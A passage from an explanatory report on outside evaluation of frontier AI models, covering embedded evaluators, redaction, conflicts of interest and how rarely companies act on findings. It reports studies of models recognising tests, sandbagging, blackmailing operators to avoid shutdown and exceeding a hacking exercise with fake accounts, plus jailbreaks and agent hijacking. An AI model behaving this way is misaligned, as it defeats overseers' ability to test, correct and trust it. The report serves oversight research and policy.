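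In October, METR could publish everything it wrote. In November it saw far more, but had to leave out much of what had persuaded it. The November redactions are a particular problem because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had all the data were unsure how to combine it. Readers would have to trust METR's judgement.

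Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders should not have to extend that much trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that other scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but says these scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring lenient ones. Anthropic holds, much as Brundage and colleagues do, that some of the information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explained its methods but omitted the prompts METR had used.

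Cotra also doubts that verification is the right goal yet, arguing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra thinks outside evaluators should instead act more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence. The Frontier Risk Report comes closer to this approach than the October review, which could only assess an argument that Anthropic had chosen to make.

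### Models that recognise a test

METR's concern about evaluation awareness has considerable experimental support. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

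Models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes the results less reliable. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting, then tried them in more than 180 test environments. Covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

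Anthropic reported a similar finding in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

The problem has continued. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026).

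Testers can agree on a result and still disagree about what it means, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, did over Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether this was because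 of better training or because the newer models had recognised the test. Users should see the same improvement if it came from training, but might not if the models had recognised the test.

Models can also understate their abilities. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test along with a document saying that developers would remove the models' mathematical skills if they scored high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when a high score had good consequences and 34% when it had bad ones. The researchers had built the incentive into the test, so the result shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often models do so in ordinary evaluations.

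### Why an honest test can still mislead

If a model thinks it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, the results accurately show how it behaves under those conditions but don't support conclusions about how it behaves in real use. This is true even if the company tests the right model, follows its stated procedure and publishes everything.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned. A test catches 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it, and every well-aligned model passes. If no model recognises the test, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. Let q be the share of misaligned models that recognise the test and behave well throughout. A misaligned model passes with probability q + 0.1(1 − q), and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing model is misaligned.

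| Misaligned models that recognise the test (q) | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

These invented figures illustrate why more testing of the same kind helps so little. If half of misaligned models recognise the test, catching all the others would only reduce the 5.8% to 5.3%. An outside evaluator who repeated the company's test would get the same misleading pass.

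Nobody knows q for a real model. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives only a partial indication, because a model may notice the test without writing that down. Training can make the problem worse, and Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

### What evaluators do about it

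Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by giving the model realistic data and tools that respond as they would in normal use. This helps, but they have to keep improving their tests as models get better at spotting inconsistencies. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also suppress internal activity associated with suspicion, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They first have to find the right activity, and most outside evaluators do not have this access.

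Extra training looks more promising than watching for suspicious scores as a way to uncover abilities that a model is hiding. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", and had another team try to identify which ones did. The second team could not do so reliably. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

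Evaluators can also rely less on staged tests. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and more to incidents from real work. METR now recommends that outsiders analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested, but evaluators see only the incidents that someone noticed and recorded.

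Many of these methods depend on reading the model's reasoning, which is useful only if the model has not learned to write what its graders like. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the practices discussed in Anthropic's August report include exposing that reasoning to "grading pressure".

Finally, evaluators can assume that a model is misaligned and check whether the company would catch it. They then don't have to judge the model's intentions, but the safety claim depends on the monitors. METR's researcher did this inside Anthropic, and METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) later reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. In December, AIAIAI.FYI reported that AISI had warned British policymakers that the monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly to keep up with the models.

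## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a company on a continuing basis, with access close to that of senior staff. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors was inside the company for only a few weeks. In mid-September 2026, five company heads publicly called for AI companies to bring in embedded evaluators: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

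In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked every frontier company to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what other companies did.

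The calls came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer that their systems had hacked other organisations during testing. Taylor (2026) concluded in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI's abilities were growing quickly while the capacity to check them was not. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wanted public, standardised testing tools. Apollo Research concluded from the incident involving Hugging Face that outsiders who tested only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose well before OpenAI had a finished model.

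Verifying that a company has slowed its AI development would also require evaluators inside it. Rivals can see when a company releases a model but not how fast it is training the next one, and no company wants to slow down alone. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to improve safety. Without evaluators inside, other companies have to take such reports on trust.

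### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes adversarial testing, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Embedded evaluators are meant to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

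The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more definite. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they can also publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic had previously held a veto over METR's review of its August risk report. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

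Anthropic also named SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, as an evaluator, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its terms on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised the same day to open its models to outside scrutiny earlier in their development. OpenAI's first priority is for assessors to examine its safety cases for training, evaluation, and internal and external deployment. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. A second priority is its safeguards, which assessors would try to get past with adversarial prompts to see whether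 they stop a model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes in realistic conditions.

Google and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, are among the six companies that agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors. This pledge is looser than Amodei's proposal. As Anthropic describes the agreement, signatories pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting anyone work inside it. Microsoft was not one of the six, so the agreement doesn't commit it to doing what Nadella called for.

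### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators responded to the company heads with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the day of the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage of AVERI. Many others run or work for evaluation organisations, so the letter is partly a profession stating the terms on which it wants to work. The signatories want all frontier companies to embed evaluators, on at least five conditions:

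1. Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. A frontier company must not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on their findings.
2. Several evaluators. Each company embeds more than one organisation, covering a range of risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
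3. Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. They can also publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, in which the company may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Protection from retaliation. The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding continues after they publish such conclusions.
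5. Access. Evaluators can use the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The third condition limits how long a company can spend redacting a report. The company cannot delay the report indefinitely while it argues over the wording, but the material it removes may stay secret permanently.

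The signatories want such conditions to be standardised and enforced, and cite the AEF-1 standard as an example. AEF-1 sets minimum terms for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Its early adopters are METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce, which used it for an evaluation about mental health.

In practice, transparency means that the adopters' reports tell readers how much is missing and whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how long it had access. If it had too little time or access, it explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk. It also shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point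 out confidential business information.

### How the companies' terms compare

OpenAI's document covers many of the same topics as the letter, but it gives the company more control over timing and gives assessors less access for some tests.

| Subject | The evaluators' letter | OpenAI's document |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Evaluators keep full editorial control | Assessors reach their own conclusions about safeguards |
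| Number of assessors | Several organisations, across a range of risks | Several assessors, each taking the parts that suit its expertise |
| What they examine | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | Safety cases from training to deployment, safeguards, and agents in realistic conditions |
| Publication | After a time-limited redaction process only | After the company has had time to fix what assessors found |
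| Redactions | Only to protect listed interests | The company may request them |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Grey-box access for testing safeguards |

It is reasonable to give companies time to fix some problems before assessors publish them. If an assessor discovers a prompt that defeats the filter on biological weapons, publishing it immediately would mainly help attackers. For the same reason, many computer security researchers give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

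An assessor might also find a problem that nobody could exploit, such as OpenAI releasing a model without a test its own safety case required. Delaying publication of that finding would protect nobody, and the company could run the missing test before the public heard about it. The report would still be useful if the assessor could describe the situation before the company fixed it. The signatories' terms would allow a delay for security reasons but would not give the company a general right to fix problems first. They would also let the assessor tell the board immediately.

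Anthropic's arrangement with METR allows the company to require some redactions, while OpenAI's wording allows it to request them. This difference matters only if an assessor can refuse OpenAI's request and still publish.

Anthropic's METR team works in the company's offices with nearly the same tools as the staff who do comparable work, which almost exactly meets the letter's fifth condition, on access. Using company hardware also keeps the company's secrets on its own machines, so it has less reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other, though METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

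The letter's third condition is harder to meet. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the embedded arrangement began. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers, but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see.

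Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the heavy redactions made the findings harder for outsiders to check, but said publishing that material would have given away commercial secrets and helped rivals speed up. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The letter might not have prevented this. A company could plausibly argue that withholding research methods useful to its rivals protects a critical interest in intellectual property, which is one of the permitted grounds for redaction. METR did have the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Such a disclosure keeps readers from mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one, but they still can't check its conclusions.

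### Who pays the evaluators

Accenture appears to fail the letter's first condition, a ban on other significant business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will also fund the evaluation directly. In its October announcement, Anthropic listed independence as a requirement and said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

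Anthropic defended its funding in the September announcement by saying that pooled or government funding would be preferable, but that it was paying because neither existed yet. Accenture would also depend less on Anthropic's money than a small evaluator would. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. That is far below the limits that other professions set on an auditor's income from one client.

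The comparison is less reassuring for Faculty, which will lead the work and could depend on it much more than its parent, Accenture, does. The low percentage also doesn't account for the rest of Accenture's relationship with Anthropic, which creates a conflict similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt sales of its own services as well as its standing with Anthropic.

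METR relies on donations instead of fees, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Anthropic therefore has no fee to withhold if METR publishes something unwelcome, which meets part of the letter's fourth condition. But METR can't do this work unless companies give it access.

That dependence is one of three reasons Gyges gives for rejecting METR as a check on Anthropic. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has inside the company. A bank can't remove its supervisors because their power comes from the law, and the banking comparison in Amodei's essay leaves this out. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. Six people can follow a few important questions, but they can't watch every training run at a leading developer.

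The objection about authority is difficult to answer while the scheme is voluntary. Expelling METR after a critical report would hurt Anthropic's public reputation, and the evaluators' freedom to publish makes it more likely that people would learn why. The company could more easily turn down inconvenient requests one at a time, as it was entitled to do during METR's autumn assessment. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks more generally whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who signed the evaluators' letter, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the companies' efforts were good but that relying on goodwill was not enough.

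### Who the evaluators know

Gyges's third reason concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Under the stricter rules for accountants, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges suspects that METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the same rules applied.

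Curi reports similar doubts in Washington, where some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have also pointed to links between people at METR and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR.

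A friend or spouse at a company might make an evaluator too lenient towards it, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous might make the same evaluator too harsh. The first problem is an ordinary conflict of interest, and rules can deal with much of it. Apollo Research, for instance, removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The second is closer to a difference of opinion, and the best protection against it is to publish enough evidence for people with other opinions to check the reasoning.

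METR replied to Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier lab are well suited to judging what models can do. This is true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Embedding several organisations with different backgrounds, as the letter's second condition requires, would do more to address the problem, because one group's personal ties and assumptions would have less influence. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen as one of many other firms that already evaluate AI systems for clients.

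### Companies testing each other's models

A rival company has the expertise to test a model and little reason to be lenient. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. Each gave the other access through its developer interface and relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

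Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It mostly placed the models in simulated situations and looked for flattery, help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

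OpenAI tested whether the two Claude models put a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's, whether they resisted adversarial prompts, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed against their instructions. The Claude models did well at putting the developer's instructions first, but were less resistant to adversarial prompts than o3 and o4-mini. On the factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors low. OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

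Anthropic published evidence that a competitor's model was at least as well behaved as its own, and neither company simply ranked its own models best, which makes the results more believable. The exercise also showed that a different set of tests can reveal problems that look less serious in the developer's own tests. But each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so the scores were not a fair ranking. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Neither company let the other examine its training, internal models or records, so the exercise could not detect omitted results.

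Commercial rivalry limits how far this can go. In late July 2025, before the companies had published their findings, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said that access for safety evaluations would continue. Embedding evaluators requires free access to a company's offices, which no company is likely to give a direct competitor. Musk went further in September 2026 and suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Curi found that some people thought this unlikely for the same reason.

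### Whether access leads to useful findings

Brookings' warning that access is not evidence applies especially to embedded evaluators, because so much of the debate about them has been about desks, laptops and permissions. An evaluator who reads internal messages for six months may form a well-informed impression that nobody else can test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

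Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to avoid this by organising the work around specific safety claims made by the developer. The embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim and report publicly. Cotra objects that companies do not yet make structured claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly test. OpenAI's document may help, because it defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and expects each claim to state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. In separate guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to specify which claim their test was meant to address.

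A claim in that form might be that a given monitor catches at least 95% of an agent's attempts to copy itself out of the company's network when the agent runs on the company's standard internal tools. An embedded evaluator could stage such attempts, count the ones the monitor missed and look for internal tools it did not cover. The claim that the company "keeps the risk of losing control low" cannot be tested with a similar count. For claims like that, Cotra's model of the evaluator as a scientist with their own hypotheses fits better than an auditor's checklist, and an employee's access is at least as useful for that kind of work.

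One weakness of claim-based work is that evaluators may look only where the company has made a claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries about a similar narrowing across the field, in which assessment neglects the harms that most affect people. The focus of the first embedded evaluators gives some support to that concern. METR concentrates on loss of control and SecureBio on biology, while Apollo Research wrote its principles for models that covertly work against their developers. OpenAI named cyber and biological risks as the two areas for tests of its safeguards. This work would do little to help someone whose chatbot encourages a delusion, or whose job application an AI system unfairly rejects.

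One reply is that outside researchers most need inside access when they study catastrophic risks. They can study how a public chatbot treats distressed users by talking to it, though they would learn more from the company's records, but they can't study an unreleased model from outside at all. The evaluators' letter also asks companies to cover a range of risks, and describes embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center's article, signed the letter. Companies may not follow its advice when they choose whom to invite next, because they have less reason to invite people who study harms their customers are already suffering.

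Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. The terms published so far mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish, with much less on what a company must do when evaluators find a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined ordinary outside evaluations and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of 179 findings of significant risk.

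## Whether companies act on outside findings

A company may change nothing even when an outside evaluator has good access, runs the right test and publishes without interference. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence of how often companies do make changes. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published their study on 18 November 2026, and the count of 154 findings without a response comes from it.

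The researchers worked from 449 reports on frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, but many gave companies nothing to fix, because a test may show that a model behaved well. The researchers therefore selected the 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

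Using the companies' frameworks makes it harder for a company to complain that outsiders invented the standard. But many frameworks are vague, so the researchers still had to judge what fell within them.

Next they applied criteria for significant risk, which 179 of the 211 findings met. They had set these criteria in advance, so they could not adjust them after seeing which findings companies had ignored. Finally they checked whether the company had publicly responded to each of the 179.

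| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with a specific and proportionate company response | 25 | 14% |

The researchers also checked whether findings had influenced policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Governments could in principle force a company to deal with a problem it had ignored, but on this evidence they almost never did.

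### What counted as a response

To count as specific and proportionate, a response had to include a definite mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and attribute it explicitly.

Suppose a university team reports that a chatbot gives dangerous chemical advice when users reword their requests. The company's response counts if it announces a new filter and credits the team's report. It does not count if the company adds the same filter without telling anyone, or if its next model refuses the reworded requests but the release notes never mention the team. A statement thanking the researchers would not count either. A detailed rebuttal, even a correct one, apparently would not count because it contains no mitigation.

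Two cases that companies made public in September 2025, which may or may not be among the study's 25, show what a full response can look like. In the first, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. OpenAI reported that the combined attack got past its protections about half the time, and that CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

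American and British government researchers found several ways to get past Claude's protections with hidden instructions, along with a new "universal jailbreak", a general method for defeating a model's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, the jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching it. The researchers had tested Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, under an arrangement that Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary.

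In both cases the testers worked closely with the company and gave its engineers a demonstrated attack to block. The company could also present the result as a success. Other findings are much harder to act on. In November 2026, too late for the study, METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. This judgement did not identify a fault that an engineer could repair. To act on it, Anthropic would have to accept METR's reading of ambiguous evidence and then decide which precautions to bring forward. Companies may therefore respond more often to security flaws than to findings about what a model can do or how a company manages risk.

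### How much the 86% shows

The main weakness of the figure is that companies may fix problems without saying so. They have some good reasons for this, since describing a repair can help attackers find the same flaw in other products. A company may also have found the problem before the outside report appeared and see no reason to credit anyone else.

If s is the share of the 154 findings that companies dealt with silently, the share of significant findings they acted on is

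(25 + 154s) / 179.

If companies made no silent fixes, they acted on 14% of the significant findings. If they silently fixed a quarter of the 154, the share rises to 35%, and if they fixed half, to 57%. They would need to have silently fixed 65 of the 154, or 42%, to have acted on most of the significant findings. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did. The study therefore concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

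Companies may also have fixed some problems before evaluators published anything, as OpenAI's terms for assessors allow. An evaluator might then leave the finding out or describe it as resolved. A study of published reports could miss some of these fixes and so make companies look less responsive than they are. It would also miss damaging findings that a company had persuaded an evaluator to redact.

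The 25 documented responses could also overstate what companies achieved, because the definition does not require anyone to test the mitigation. A filter might block the exact prompts in a report and let through close variations. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new risk assessment, so the evaluator who discovered a problem may have no way to check that it has gone. (Casper is a co-author of that paper too, so the two works are not independent of each other.)

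Classification errors are less of a threat to the overall result. Deciding whether a risk is significant or a response proportionate takes judgement, and other researchers might have classified some findings differently. But even if the team had wrongly dismissed 20 adequate responses, 75% of the significant findings would still have lacked an adequate response.

The 86% is also not the chance that a company will ignore the next report, because one report on one model can produce several findings, and a single decision by the company may settle them all. Companies also had little time to respond to the most recent findings, since those from August 2026 were less than four months old when the study came out.

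Even if silent fixes are common, outsiders can't verify that these fixes make models safer. A business that built a product on a faulty model can't tell whether it is still exposed. Other developers can't learn from the repair, and evaluators don't know whether to keep testing for the flaw.

Companies' safety documents also indicate how much outside work matters to them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and classes 68% as internal, which leaves about 166 from outside. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and the developers fund some of them. System cards accompany release decisions, but a citation in one does not show that the result changed a decision.

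### What overseers in other industries can require

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently to outside findings with formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

Outside evaluators need access before they can produce findings for a company to act on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at working nuclear plants, and the plants' owners cannot remove them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), outside evaluators of AI have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, and the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems did not take place until March 2026. AI companies decide whether such assessments happen.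 The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its member firms' practices for using third-party assessments "where appropriate".

A duty to respond can be useful even when the overseer has no power to order a fix. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. However, US law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends, stating whether the department will adopt it and giving reasons for any refusal. The board then publicly tracks the outcome. This is probably the closest model for AI evaluators, who also depend on persuasion. Under a similar rule, each of the 154 findings would get a public answer, even if the company only said that it disagreed.

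Some regulators can also force a company to act. The Food and Drug Administration can order a recall of dangerous food and withdraw its approval of a drug. The Federal Aviation Administration can issue a directive that airlines must follow before they fly an affected aircraft again. AI evaluators have no comparable power, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedding them do not include such a power. Some recent AI laws do give governments powers over developers.

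Financial regulation has an effective form of follow-up. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months, then publishes it if the firm has not fixed the problem. Unlike OpenAI's terms for assessors, this rule sets a deadline for the fix and lets the board decide whether the fix is good enough.

METR and Apollo Research unsurprisingly have weaker powers than these bodies, which are part of government or get their powers from legislation, because both are private organisations. Government AI institutes are a fairer comparison, and they too have worked mainly as partners of the companies. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help leading developers improve their security. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026)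 similarly treats outside tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A company can consider such evidence and decide not to act on it, which it can't do with a regulator's order.

### Adding a response and a retest

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) proposes several of the missing steps. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would assess AI systems under the supervision of an oversight body. After an assessment, the company would have to tell both the IVO and the oversight body in writing what it had done about the findings and why. The IVO would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the repairs had introduced new faults.

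In the chatbot example, the company would report its new filter and explain why it chose this over retraining the model. The IVO would try the original prompts, then new versions of them, and then legitimate chemistry questions to see whether the filter had made the chatbot useless to students. If the company thought the finding was wrong, it would have to say so in a record that the oversight body could read.

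Such a system would have drawbacks. Evaluators make mistakes, and a company forced to act on every adverse finding might waste effort on the results of badly designed tests. A duty to reply with reasons avoids much of this problem because the company can decline to act. Choosing a deadline is harder, since 90 days suits aircraft that fly for decades better than models that a developer may replace within months. Retests also need staff, and there are few qualified evaluators, so reserving retests for the most serious findings would make sense. The proposal calls for retesting to be proportionate.

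Mandatory follow-up could also damage the cooperation that led to the 2025 repairs. CAISI and AISI found serious flaws partly because companies voluntarily gave them unusual access, and a company that expects every finding to create a legal duty may offer less. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem because they have a right of access as well as a right to a response. If AI evaluators gained only the right to a response, companies could limit their obligations by giving them less access.

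The proposal would give the full report, including confidential information, to the company and the oversight body. When an evaluation covers both a developer's model and another business's use of it, each would receive the findings relevant to its system without the other's secrets. Lessons that apply across evaluations, such as recurring kinds of failure, would be shared anonymously. The company could still keep a sensitive repair from the public, but the oversight body would know whether the company had made the repair and whether it had passed the retest.

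## Proving a test result without revealing the model

An evaluator who retests a repaired model needs questions the developer has not seen, so that the model can't have learned the answers. The developer won't hand over the weights because they might leak. The evaluator also wants to know that the answers came from the real model, and the developer wants to know that the evaluator ran a fair test and kept no copy of the weights.

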